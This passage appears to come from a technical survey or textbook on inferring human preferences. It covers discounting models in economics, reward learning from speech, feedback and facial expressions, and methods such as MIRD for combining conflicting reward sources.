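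Economists infer rewards from real decisions with *dynamic discrete choice* models, which lead to nearly the same formulas as inverse reinforcement learning but explain variation in behaviour differently. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes these models as giving each action an extra reward, called a *preference shock*, that the person can see but the researcher cannot. The person always picks the best action, but if the shocks follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, the choice probabilities take the Boltzmann form. A researcher using this model treats unexplained choices as reasonable responses to unseen circumstances, while one using a Boltzmann model may treat them as mistakes.

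Researchers cannot infer both the rewards and the discounting from choices alone. In a problem with 10 situations and two actions in each, even unlimited data give only 10 independent choice probabilities. If the researcher fixes the reward of one action in every situation, 211 unknowns remain: 10 rewards, one discount factor and 200 beliefs about what each action leads to. If the researcher also assumes that people's beliefs match the real frequencies, which economists call *rational expectations*, there are still 11 unknowns, one more than the number of choice probabilities.

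A construction in the survey makes the problem concrete. Set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes it. These rewards reproduce the behaviour exactly. They also make every situation worth zero, once the model counts the benefit of responding to later shocks, so the weight on the future has no effect. For the naive woman at the gym, who joins 73% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time, the rewards are:

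- joining: ln 0.73 = −0.31, and staying at home: ln 0.27 = −1.31
- exercising: −1.31, and going home from the gym: −0.31
- enjoying the benefits: 0

With these rewards, she could discount exponentially or hyperbolically, at any rate, and behave in the same way.

The usual remedy is to assume a discount factor in advance. Researchers can also restrict the rewards to a formula with few parameters, or observe several people who share the same rewards but plan over different horizons. Another approach uses an *exclusion restriction*, something that changes a person's future but not the reward she gets from acting now. Suppose two women have the same health and income, but one can expect to live longer because her mother did. If they care nothing about the future, they should make the same choices, so any difference between their choices is evidence of how they weight the future.

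Even a valid exclusion restriction may leave more than one possible discount factor. *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) reports that under exponential discounting, one such restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, and in some important special cases to a single value.

### Mammograms

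Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied this idea to women's decisions to have a mammogram, an X-ray that screens for breast cancer. It has an immediate cost, such as discomfort or anxiety, and a benefit that may come years later. They used *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, in which rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps away have weights of:

1, bγ, bγ², bγ³

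The present-bias factor b further discounts everything that isn't immediate. A value of 1 gives ordinary exponential discounting. The parameter b̃ is the present bias the person expects to have in future. It equals b for a sophisticated person and 1 for a completely naive one, and values in between describe someone who partly foresees their bias.

The data came from a long-running American survey that interviews people every two years. The sample had 12,307 observations of 7,021 women aged 51 to 64 without a cancer diagnosis, and 76% of the observations included a mammogram. Fang and Wang assumed that only health, income and the shocks affected the immediate reward of getting a mammogram rather than skipping it, so age, race, marriage, education, insurance, and a parent's longevity and education could affect the decision only through future survival, health and income.

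The estimates of b and γ were both about 0.72 when the model used information about mothers, and between 0.75 and 0.80 when it used information about fathers instead. With the estimates based on mothers, a benefit one two-year step away gets 52% of the weight of an immediate one, and each further step multiplies the weight by about 0.72. The estimate of b̃ was 0.9999 in both versions. According to the model, then, women who skip a mammogram because of present bias expect not to have that bias next time.

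These conclusions depend on the exclusion restrictions, some of which are doubtful. Insurance can lower the immediate cost of a mammogram. Insured women were more likely to have one, but insurance did not predict a lower chance of dying within two years. Women with a long-lived mother or father were less likely to die, but those with a long-lived mother had fewer mammograms and those with a long-lived father had slightly more.

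The assumption of rational expectations may cause a larger error. In the estimates, having a mammogram was associated with about 41% lower odds of dying from any cause within two years. Fang and Wang cite a 35% reduction in deaths from breast cancer for women over 50, and a reduction of that size in one cause of death cannot lower all deaths by 41%. Women who have mammograms probably also look after their health in other ways. But the model assumes that women expect the mammogram to produce the whole difference. A woman who correctly expects a smaller benefit may therefore look impatient.

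Other estimates of present bias vary widely. Fang and Wang cite earlier work that put the discount rate for the first year at 238% for single mothers choosing between work and welfare, and at about 149% for low-wage job seekers. A study of saving and credit-card debt found discount rates of 48.5% in the short term and 4.3% in the long term. These groups may differ, but all three estimates rely on assumed formulas, and the job-search results changed with the assumed distribution of wages.

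### The dispute over the proof

Fang and Wang claimed to prove that, with enough exclusion restrictions, data of this kind almost always determine the rewards and all three discounting parameters. Abbring and Daljord showed that the proof does not establish this. The restrictions give the model more equations than unknowns, so for almost any set of numbers used as data, no parameter values satisfy every equation. Fang and Wang argued that the true parameters must satisfy the equations, because they generated the data, and that therefore no others do.

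The last step does not follow, because having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. Abbring and Daljord give an example. Suppose that, in a model, three measurements each equal the sum of the same two unknown numbers. Three measurements picked at random would almost never be equal, so usually no pair of numbers fits. But if the model is true and all three measurements are 10, the unknowns could be 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or any other pair with that sum.

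Despite this criticism, the parameters may still be identifiable in some other way. Identification is easier for a sophisticated person, because the choices she expects to make next time match those people make in the data. A naive person's expectations do not appear in the data, so a researcher has to infer them as well. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves that when a sophisticated person faces a fixed final date, changes in her choices over time determine her rewards and the parameters b and γ.

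For example, if her rewards stay the same, her choices on the last date depend only on those rewards, because no later dates follow. Her choices one date earlier then reveal the weight bγ, and her choices two dates earlier reveal bγ². Dividing the second weight by the first gives γ, and dividing bγ by γ gives b.

In 2019 Abbring and Daljord still considered the partly naive case an open question. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) again rejects Fang and Wang's proof but says their model is "possibly" identified. The paper's own model does not allow for partial naivety. The women in the survey were estimated to be almost completely naive, but there is still no valid general proof that such data can determine how naive people are.

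### Impatience or difficulty in judging delays

Choices that look hyperbolic may not reflect how people weight the future. Fang and Wang note that experiments often find the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting predicts, but that Rubinstein offered a different explanation in 2003. People might, for instance, see 30 and 31 days as so similar that they compare only the sums of money, but see today and tomorrow as quite different. They might also find delayed rewards hard to value and make a rough guess.

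Rough guesses can look like hyperbolic discounting. In a made-up example, a woman discounts exponentially, with γ = 0.9 per month. She values immediate money correctly, but for any delay she is unsure how much to discount, so she averages the correct weight with one half. Her weights are 0.70 for one month, 0.66 for two, 0.39 for twelve and 0.38 for thirteen. The first month of delay multiplies the value by 0.70 and the thirteenth by 0.96, although the correct multiplier is always 0.9.

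She now reverses her preferences. She takes $100 today over $115 in a month, because she values the $115 at only $80.50, but she prefers $115 in 13 months to $100 in 12. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting concludes that she is impatient about the present and may offer to lock her into a plan. But by her own discount factor, $115 in a month is worth $103.50 now, so she needs help with the arithmetic instead.

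To separate the two explanations, a researcher could ask people to value sums that are paid today but shrink by a fixed percentage several times over. This removes the delay while keeping the calculation difficult. If people's valuations followed the same curve as they do for delayed payments, impatience could not be the reason.

Noise can also look like impatience. In the earlier biscuit and cake example, a woman with γ = 0.7 and β = 1 chose a cake worth 5 to her 67% of the time. A more patient but less reliable woman, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.27, would choose it just as often, so this frequency alone cannot distinguish them. Offering both foods immediately would distinguish them if β stayed the same, because the first woman would then pick the cake 98% of the time and the second 75%. But if delayed rewards are harder to judge, the second woman's β may be 1 for immediate choices and 0.27 for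 delayed ones. She would then also pick the cake 98% of the time, and the test would wrongly suggest that she is impatient.

Changing the size of the delayed reward works better. If the cake is worth 2 instead of 5, the impatient woman picks it 42% of the time and the noisy one 53%. Impatience can change which option she picks more often, while noise only pulls her choices towards an even split. To make this comparison, the observer must know what the cakes are worth to her, which is the unknown in reward inference.

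How much noise an observer assumes therefore affects what they conclude about a person's wants. In the example with three outings, Evans and colleagues found that the probability that the person prefers the café rose above 0.59 when their prior made high noise less likely. An observer who expects people to be unreliable will attribute the one café visit to chance, while one who expects them to be reliable will look for a temptation that explains the other two outings.

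## Learning a reward from speech and facial expressions

Alice may have walked to the doughnut shop because of temptation, ignorance or chance, and an observer can't tell which from her route alone. If she says afterwards that she should have gone to the café, or grimaces at her doughnut, the observer has more evidence. But using that evidence requires separate models of how she speaks and makes facial expressions, with assumptions about what she was evaluating, what she knew, and how her evaluation led to her words or expression.

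| Feedback | What she evaluates | What she needs to know | How the evaluation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction ("Take the JetBlue flight") | The options in front of her | What the options are and what they lead to | She names the option she wants |
| Description ("I like JetBlue") | A feature, wherever it occurs | Her own tastes, and which features will matter later | She names the feature and says how good or bad it is |
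| Evaluation ("Good job") | What the robot has just done | What it did, and what else it could have done | Her words are positive or negative |
| Facial expression | An event she has just seen or sees coming | What happened, and what she had expected | Her face moves, sometimes late and sometimes for somebody else's benefit |

Reward-rational choice treats a sentence as a choice among the things a person might have said. A wince is harder to describe that way because people don't choose it from a set of options. Researchers who work with facial expressions have instead mostly used examples to learn how reactions relate to reward.

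### From a sentence to a reward

When someone booking a trip says "the JetBlue flight", she is picking a flight and also revealing something about her tastes. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, give the listener a human model with one term for each:

P(sentence | R, options) = α × P_action + (1 − α) × P_reward

P_action is the probability of the sentence if she first chooses the flight she wants and then looks for words that will get it booked. P_reward is its probability if she describes what she likes, whatever flights are on offer. α sets how much she thinks about the present booking rather than future ones. The listener uses this formula as the likelihood in Bayes' theorem.

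In a made-up example, the options are an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap Delta flight. The listener considers three equally likely reward functions. "The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" both identify the first option, so suppose that someone who wants it uses each phrase half the time. Suppose also that someone describing her tastes mentions JetBlue 80% of the time if that is what she cares about, and 10% of the time otherwise. With α = 0.5, the sentence "the JetBlue flight" has these probabilities:

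| Reward function | P_action | P_reward | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes JetBlue | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Likes expensive flights | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Likes cheap flights | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to 1, so it is also the posterior. We could not distinguish the first two reward functions using only the chosen flight, or the last two using only the description.

The same sentence means something different in another context. If both flights cost the same, a person who cares only about price picks one at random, and "the JetBlue flight" is the only phrase that identifies the first option. The posterior is then 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and the listener has learned nothing about whether the speaker prefers cheap flights to expensive ones.

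To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired up online workers for a booking game. One player received secret preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops, and described the best of three flights. The other player tried to book that flight. Each game lasted up to six rounds, with new flights in each round, and the games produced 2,568 messages in total. The researchers then measured how often each version of the model, given these messages, picked the right flight from three new ones.

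| Listener | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% |
| P_action only | 52.8% |
| P_reward only | 57.8% |
| Both, with α = 0.5 | 59.1% |
| Knows three of the eight preferences exactly | 60.2% |

Most of the gain over P_action came from treating the words as a description of the person's preferences. The descriptions helped most in the early rounds, because people tended to mention their strongest preferences first and then repeat them, whereas each further choice of flight revealed a new trade-off. Some messages listed several likes and dislikes, while others gave just enough information to pick out one flight. If the listener could have used the more reliable of the two terms for each message, it would have reached 62.9%, so one fixed α did not suit everybody.

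These scores may be higher than in ordinary use, because the test set contained only the 91 games in which the players communicated best. The preferences were also random numbers that the players had to put into words, and people describing their own tastes might speak differently.

### How far ahead the speaker is thinking

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, explain why a speaker would choose an instruction or a description. Their example is a guide who advises a mushroom picker. An instruction names one mushroom to pick and is no help in a patch where that mushroom doesn't grow. A description, such as "spotted mushrooms are worth +1", is useful in every patch. If the picker will make H choices after hearing the sentence, and only the first patch is visible, the sentence is worth:

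(1/H) × reward in the visible patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in other patches

The guide picks a sentence by the Boltzmann formula, using these values.

Suppose an instruction earns the picker a reward of 2 in the visible patch and 0.2 on average elsewhere, while a description earns 1.5 in the visible patch and 0.9 on average elsewhere. The instruction is better if the picker chooses only once, in the visible patch, but if the picker also makes a second choice elsewhere, the description is better, with an average reward of 1.2 per choice compared with 1.1 for the instruction.

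A listener who doesn't know H can infer it from whether the speaker gives an instruction or a description. With β = 3 and equal prior probabilities for H = 1, 2 and 4, the instruction raises the probability of H = 1 from 33% to 55%, and the description lowers it to 12%. After an instruction, the listener should therefore conclude little more than that this mushroom is better than its neighbours. This calculation gives a joint posterior over reward functions and human models, where H is the unknown part of the human model.

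In the experiment, 99 people gave 2,772 pieces of advice to imaginary tourists, choosing from menus of instructions and descriptions. They could see each tourist's next patch and knew whether 0, 1 or 3 unknown patches would follow. Nearly everyone used both, but most preferred instructions for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips, as the theory predicts.

Sumers and colleagues then used the advice to choose mushrooms in new patches, where always picking the best one would earn 1.75 on average. A listener that inferred H, the length of the trip, earned 0.94, and one that knew the true H earned 0.93. Listeners that always assumed H = 1 or H = 4 did worse than the one that inferred it. Knowing H was no better than inferring it because people did not follow the theory exactly. When the listeners went on learning by trial and error, however, the one that knew H had slightly lower regret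 than the one that inferred it.

People also departed from the theory by regularly choosing the true rating even when an exaggerated one, such as +2 for a +1 feature, would have earned the tourist more. In theory, a guide who cares only about the tourist's reward should exaggerate in those cases. A listener that expected honesty could have drawn stronger conclusions from the same advice.

### Praise, criticism and silence

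People who watch a robot also comment on what it has already done. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, use a standard program to score how positive or negative a comment is, then work out which features it is about. "Good job" is about everything the robot just did, "top left would have been better" is about the objects in that corner, and "yellow is bad" is about yellow. The human model is:

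score of the comment = average reward of the features it is about + noise

For example, suppose a robot expects each feature to be worth 0, with a standard deviation of 5, and the noise has a variance of 1/2, as in the study. The robot collects a pink square and a yellow circle and hears praise with a score of 6. It now estimates that each is worth 5.8, because the praise applies equally to both. Next it hears that yellow circles are bad, with a score of −6. Its estimate for yellow circles falls to −5.6, and its estimate for pink squares rises to 16.3, because pink squares must now account for the praise. If the teacher was only being polite, the estimate for pink squares is much too high.

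The researchers first studied how people teach each other. In each of 104 pairs, a learner had eight seconds per level to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. A teacher who could see the values then sent messages. Teachers gave evaluations in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%, with the instructions phrased as what the learner should have done. Teachers relied on descriptions at first and moved to praise as learners improved.

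Another 148 people then taught one of three programs. Scores are percentages of the maximum possible, averaged over ten levels.

| Learner | Score with a live teacher |
|---|---|
| Takes comments literally | 34.7 |
| Neural network trained on the earlier games | 35.0 |
| Also interprets what the teacher leaves out | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The human learners had an advantage because they also saw their score after each level, but some of them ignored their teachers.

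The third program also treated a neutral comment such as "pink circles" as praise, and it lowered its estimate of every feature that the teacher did not mention. The second rule suits a game in which teachers mainly mention what is worth collecting, but a home robot that followed it could take an owner's silence about her cat as a sign that she dislikes the cat.

Leaving something unmentioned can have other meanings. In Lin and colleagues' model, a traveller who mentions only the airline may still care about price, so the listener stays uncertain about it. *Masked IRL* (2025) instead trains a robot's reward function to ignore whatever a large language model classifies as irrelevant to the instruction. This can keep the robot from learning accidental patterns, such as a demonstrator happening to keep her arm high while avoiding a laptop. But if the language model wrongly classifies something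 she cares about as irrelevant, the reward function will ignore it. If the instruction is too vague, as when somebody says only "stay away", the language model uses the demonstrations to infer what the robot should stay away from.

### Learning from faces

*Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), an early study of faces, used very little theory. A program chose a grip for each object it was about to grasp, a task modelled on artificial hands. The user pressed a button when the grip was wrong, and one version of the program also learned which of the user's expressions tended to come before a press. When each of 15 rounds introduced a new object, users pressed the button an average of 137.4 times with this version, compared with 623.6 times with a version that received no facial input.

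The program learned to keep switching grips until the user looked pleased, not which grip suits which object, so it could not have chosen the right grip without the user present. The version without the camera identified each object only by a label, so nothing it learned about one object could help with another. All the data came from one trained user, whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible, which made the expressions closer to instructions than to spontaneous reactions.

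*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses reactions from people who are not trying to teach. Its method first learns how facial expressions relate to rewards in a task where the rewards are known, then uses that relationship to interpret expressions where the rewards are unknown.

#### Collecting the reactions

Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, each watched three rounds of a simulated taxi driving around a grid. The taxi earned $6 for a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on these sums, so they had a reason to care about the result. The taxi switched at random between driving toward passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so viewers saw plenty of each. Cui and colleagues told the viewers that their reactions were being recorded for research,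 but not that a program would learn from them.

The six researchers then tested whether they themselves could rank the three kinds of object by value while watching the recorded faces beside a disguised version of the game. They scored the rankings with *Kendall's τ*, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so random guessing averages 0. The researchers averaged 0.21. One scored 0.57, which was significantly better than chance, and the worst scored −0.18. The faces evidently contained some information, but most of the researchers could not use it reliably.

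#### From a face to a ranking

A program called OpenFace turned the videos into measurements of facial muscles and head movements. A neural network then learned to predict from a few seconds of these measurements whether the viewer had just seen +6, −1 or −5. The researchers gave the network no information about the game so that they could reuse the network for other tasks.

To rank the objects, the program considers all six ways of assigning the three rewards to them. Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger, and from the viewer's face the network gives probabilities of 0.5 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.2 for −5. The probability that passengers are worth +6 rises from 1/3 to 0.5. After three such pickups it is:

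0.5³ / (0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³) = 0.78

This calculation assumes that the reactions are independent and that the three rewards were about equally common in the training data.

The network's rankings were significantly better than random (p = 0.0024) on rounds held out of training, with viewers who were in the training data. This result depended partly on extra labels, such as "frown" and "nod", which two of the researchers had added to the training videos by hand. Without these labels, the result was weaker but still significant (p = 0.02).

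#### Live reactions and a different robot

Next, the taxi had to learn from live reactions. As it drove, it updated the probability of each ranking and followed the plan that suited the most probable one. In nine of the ten sessions, each with a new viewer, it earned more than a random policy would, and in seven it ended up favouring rewards that led to the best behaviour. Because of the pandemic, the researchers had to run these sessions at home with unpaid friends, who had less reason to care about the taxi's earnings.

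Finally, 14 of the original viewers watched a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans into a recycling bin. Each person saw seven of eight prepared movements. The researchers reduced the network's output to a score for how positive a face looked, averaged it over each movement and then over viewers, and ranked the movements by the result. This ranking correlated with the true one (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). Because it pools all the viewers' reactions, it gives little evidence of how well the method would work for a robot with one owner.

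The statistical tests compared the network only with random guessing. They show that the network extracted some information about reward from faces, but not whether a robot that can also ask a question or offer a button would gain much from watching faces.

### Does a face mean the same thing twice?

The main objection to reading rewards from faces is that the same expression can have different causes. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval, but Cui and colleagues point out that a smile may express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They also cite research on cultural differences in how people read faces. Some psychologists they cite regard expressions as tools for influencing other people, which would make expressions depend on who is watching. In Cui and colleagues' own data, nods tended to follow good events and frowns bad ones, but smiles, among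 the most common reactions, had no strong connection with either.

The average connection may be weak because smiles are weak evidence for everyone, or because they mean different things in different people. Suppose Ana smiles after 60% of good events and 20% of bad ones, while Ben smiles after 30% of good events and 60% of bad ones. On average, they smile after 45% of good events and 40% of bad ones, so a smile is almost worthless as evidence to an observer who knows only the averages. But an observer who knows each person's habits can infer that the odds of a good event triple when Ana smiles and halve when Ben does.

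Defenders of the approach can therefore reply that an observer should learn what expressions mean for a particular person and task. Recent studies of how people react to robot errors give this some support. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) reconstruct a bystander's expression from a camera worn around the neck and use the expression to detect a robot's mistakes. Their system generalises especially well to new data from people it has already seen. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports success within individuals, but does not test its models on new people.

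Context is harder to handle than identity. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) warns that reactions are ambiguous without context and can make a robot detect errors that never happened. Even so, facial expressions may transfer between tasks better than speech does. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes a comparison of an assembly task and a negotiation, which suggested that signs of emotion carried over but spoken feedback was specific to the setting. Many studies in this field are small and cover only one kind of task, as *RFM-HRI* (2026) notes when introducing its recordings of people working with a faulty hospital robot.

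A personal model of expressions also needs examples with known rewards, much like the calibration phase that Ghosal and colleagues use to measure β. Detecting an error is only part of learning a reward. If Ana frowns when a robot hands her a cup, the robot may learn that something is wrong without learning whether she wanted a different cup, a fuller one or no cup.

Facial expressions are also hard to interpret because they depend on what the person expected. If Ana expects a reward of 6 and gets 2, she may frown, and if she expects −5 and gets −1, she may look relieved. An observer who takes her face as a direct measure of reward will conclude that she prefers −1 to 2. Cui and colleagues trained models to predict other quantities from faces, including surprise and how much better an action was than the alternatives. None of these models worked on new data, possibly because consecutive moments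 looked almost identical but had different labels.

### Language models that read reactions

A researcher can ask a language model to interpret people's reactions instead of collecting examples from each person. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) does this for recorded video conversations that averaged about half an hour. After each conversation, one participant rated how good or bad she had felt during it. The goal was to find which of her partner's remarks led to that rating.

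The researchers measured a speaker's pitch, loudness, gaze, nods, smiles and apparent emotions, and described them in words in the transcript. They then instructed the language model o3-mini to divide the conversation's overall rating among the partner's remarks so that the parts added up to the total. A rating of 10 might become +12 for a sympathetic question, −2 for an interruption and 0 for everything else. A smaller model learned to predict these numbers from the text alone, and its predictions served as the reward for training a chatbot. Human evaluators rated the chatbot's conversations higher than those from earlier methods, with the largest gains on emotional and social qualities.

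The total barely restricts the division, since +2 for the question and +8 for the interruption would also add up to 10. The language model chooses a division using its beliefs about people, so those beliefs are the human model here, although nobody has written them down. If o3-mini mistakes Ben's laughter for pleasure, the small model will learn to reward whatever made him uncomfortable. One of the paper's automatic tests would not reveal this mistake, because it checks whether the learned rewards are higher when the listener's face looks positive. The researchers also trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the differences. Even a perfect division of the rating would measure how pleasant each remark was, and someone may want a useful conversation even if it is unpleasant.

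*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses brain signals instead of facial expressions. It decodes them into a reward for a simulated robot arm that has to move objects around obstacles. The arm learned much better than with a reward that was rarely available, and about as well as with a detailed reward. A brain signal is harder to fake than a smile, but it still reflects what the person believes she is seeing.

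### When words, faces and actions share a mistake

Speech and expressions can correct some errors in a model of behaviour. If Alice says she regrets the doughnut, her words are evidence against the theory that she simply prefers doughnuts. But they cannot correct an error that affects all of a person's feedback. Suppose a woman loves cake but wrongly believes the one on the table contains nuts, to which she is allergic. She takes the biscuit, tells the robot not to serve her the cake, and frowns when it does. The three signals agree because they come from the same false belief.

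In a made-up calculation, each signal against the cake has a probability of 0.75 if she dislikes cake and 0.25 if she likes it. An observer who multiplies the three likelihoods gets odds of 3³ = 27 to 1 that she dislikes cake. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that she holds the false belief, whatever her tastes, and that it makes each signal 75% likely even if she likes cake. The probability of all three signals is then:

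- if she dislikes cake: 0.75³ = 0.422
- if she likes cake: 0.9 × 0.25³ + 0.1 × 0.75³ = 0.056

The odds are only 7.5 to 1. They can never exceed 10 to 1 no matter how many instructions, frowns and refusals the observer adds, because a false belief would explain all of them.

Cui and colleagues largely avoided this problem by telling viewers what each object was worth and letting them drive the taxi before watching it. They acknowledge that reactions depend on a person's understanding of the task and the robot, which may change as she watches. Outside a laboratory, a passenger who believes that a self-driving car is about to hit something may grab the wheel, shout and look terrified, even if the car has already begun to brake.

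A description is less likely to reflect the same error, because it can be about her tastes rather than the object in front of her. If the woman says that she loves cake but can't eat nuts, the observer learns what she wants and why she refused, and can then check the recipe for nuts.

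## Tests of combined models and combined feedback

A woman who says she loves cake but keeps choosing biscuits gives a robot conflicting evidence about what she wants. Researchers have tested several ways to combine such evidence, but the tests are hard to compare because some combine finished reward functions, some combine types of feedback, and others combine neural networks. The results also depend on what the researchers compared the combination with and whether they knew the true reward. If they didn't, they can show that two methods behave differently, but not which one is closer to what a person wants.

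### Two rewards that cannot both be right

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from language confidently infers that she prefers toast, and one that learns from behaviour confidently infers that she prefers cake. She may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may be giving in to temptation when she eats cake, despite wanting to eat healthily. At least one method is wrong, but their answers alone don't show which.

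Multiplying the likelihoods here can give the highest probability to an option that neither kind of feedback favors on its own. In a made-up example, Alice wants toast, cake or pasta, each with a prior probability of 1/3. Her words have a likelihood of 0.9 if she wants toast, 0.1 if she wants pasta and 0.001 if she wants cake. Her meals have a likelihood of 0.9 if she wants cake, 0.1 if she wants pasta and 0.001 if she wants toast. The products are 0.0009 for toast, 0.0009 for cake and 0.01 for pasta, so the posterior probability of pasta is 85%.

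That conclusion would be correct if both human models were right, but allowing for a small chance of error in each removes the false confidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that her words are a random pick from the three foods, and a separate 10% chance that her meals are. Toast and cake then get 40% each and pasta gets 21%.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a perfect model of human biases, so they look for a way to combine two reward functions that works even when one is wrong for unknown reasons.

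### What a combined answer should do

They assume that a robot will act on the combined distribution but can learn more later. The robot should do something useful now, avoid destroying options it may need, and ask good questions. They also assume that a reward function is a weighted sum of features, and they want the distribution to have four properties:

- It includes every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, because a source may be wrong about cake and right about toast.
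- It includes the trade-offs that lie between those of the two sources.
- It keeps any behaviour that both sources recommend.
- It gives the behaviours recommended by the two sources about equal probability.

One of their examples, about booking a flight, shows why the trade-offs in between matter. Alice can take a 9-hour flight for $1, a 5-hour flight for $2, a 2-hour flight for $6 or a 1-hour flight for $9. She says she wants the shortest flight, which suggests weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, and these make the $9 flight best. Her past bookings suggest −9 per dollar and −1 per hour, which make the $1 flight best. If a dollar and an hour count equally, the $2 flight is best, and if an hour counts twice as much as a dollar, the $6 flight is best. Taking each weight from one of the two sources never produces that last trade-off, so an assistant that considered only such mixtures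 would have no reason to ask about the $6 flight.

The requirement about agreement has strong, medium and weak forms. The strong form applies to each feature separately. If both sources would lead a robot to use soap, every reward function in the distribution must also lead it to use soap, even if the sources disagree about everything else. The medium form applies only when the two sources lead to entirely the same behaviour. The weak form applies only when all the feature-by-feature mixtures of the two also lead to that behaviour.

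### The algorithm and its rivals

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD), which combines behaviours instead of weights. To draw one reward function from the distribution, the program:

1. picks a number b between 0 and 1 at random;
2. simulates a set of paths, each of which comes from a planner with the first reward function with probability b, and otherwise from a planner with the second;
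3. applies inverse reinforcement learning to the whole set, as if one person with a single goal had produced it.

They prove that each reward function drawn in this way leads to a mixture of the two planners' behaviour. Acting on such a reward function therefore earns at least as much true reward as acting on the worse of the two inputs. This guarantee is weak if both inputs are bad, and it holds only in the environment used for the simulation. The proof also assumes that the simulated paths match the planners' average behaviour exactly, which requires a large number of paths.

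A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates planners that use the feature-by-feature mixtures as well as the two inputs. The five competing methods work directly on the weights. The table shows Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own assessment.

| Method | Feature-by-feature mixtures | Trade-offs in between | Keeps agreed behaviour | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two inputs | No | No | Medium | No |
| Normal distribution around their average | Yes | Yes | No | No |
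| Random weighted averages of the inputs | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
| Random weighted averages of the mixtures | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| One mixture picked at random | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
| MIRD | No | No | Strong | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

### A robot in a kitchen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen. A robot can turn flour into dough and then turn the dough into cake or toast, or it can turn the flour directly into pasta. No step is reversible. The robot picks the action with the highest value of:

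Q(s, a) − λ × (average loss of future value, compared with doing nothing)

The average is over the reward functions in the combined distribution, so the robot is less likely to take an action that has low reward under some of them. The number λ sets how cautious the robot is.

In one test, both inputs valued pasta at 1. One also valued cake at 3 and toast at 0, and the other reversed these two values. A mixture that takes the zero for toast from the first input and the zero for cake from the second values only pasta. The four methods that include this mixture kept the flour. MIRD and the weighted averages of the inputs made dough, which ruled out pasta, and the additive method went on to make cake or toast.

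Krasheninnikov and colleagues used this situation in two tests. In the test for feature-by-feature mixtures, they counted keeping the flour as success. In the test for the strong form of agreement, they counted making dough as success, because neither input would lead the robot to make pasta. Each method passed one test and failed the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues never specified what Alice really wants, so the tests cannot show which method has lower regret.

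In another test, cake had a value of 1 in one input and about 0.1 in the other. The robot baked a cake with every method except the one based on a normal distribution. That distribution had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which left a 22% chance that cake was undesirable, so the robot didn't bake one.

In the last test, which concerned balance, one input valued toast at 1 and the other valued cake at between 0.01 and 0.7. The desired behaviour was to make dough and then stop. The additive method always made toast because toast had the higher value. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to make this mistake, although they sometimes did nothing. If all the simulated paths lead to toast, the inferred reward for dough can be negative.

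MIRD-IF was less balanced than MIRD because two of the four feature-by-feature mixtures favour toast and only one favours cake. For the same reason, picking one mixture at random is not balanced here either, although the table lists it as balanced.

### Being informative or being safe

How cautious the robot should be depends on how its sources go wrong. If one source is right about everything and the other is not, Alice wants cake or toast, and making dough is safe. If each source is equally likely to be right about each food, independently, there is a 1/4 chance that she wants neither. Suppose making dough now gains 0.1 in saved time if she wants cake or toast, but loses 1 if she wants pasta, because she can no longer have it. Making dough is then worthwhile only if the chance that she wants pasta is below 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, so the robot should make dough in the first case and wait in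 the second.

Assigning high confidence to the points on which the sources agree lets the robot do more, but leads to more damage when both sources are wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD for a robot that has to act on the distribution, and MIRD-IF when it matters more that the distribution includes the true reward function, for example because the robot will move to a new environment. Neither algorithm can be used to determine how often people's words and actions mislead in the same way, because that requires evidence about people.

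MIRD could also combine reward functions inferred from the same behaviour under two different human models. Unlike the joint posterior, it would not account for how well each model had predicted that behaviour, unless someone adjusted the distribution of b to do so. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test this use of MIRD. They wrote most of the input reward functions by hand and inferred the rest from the fact that the kitchen already contained a cake.

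### Demonstrations followed by comparisons

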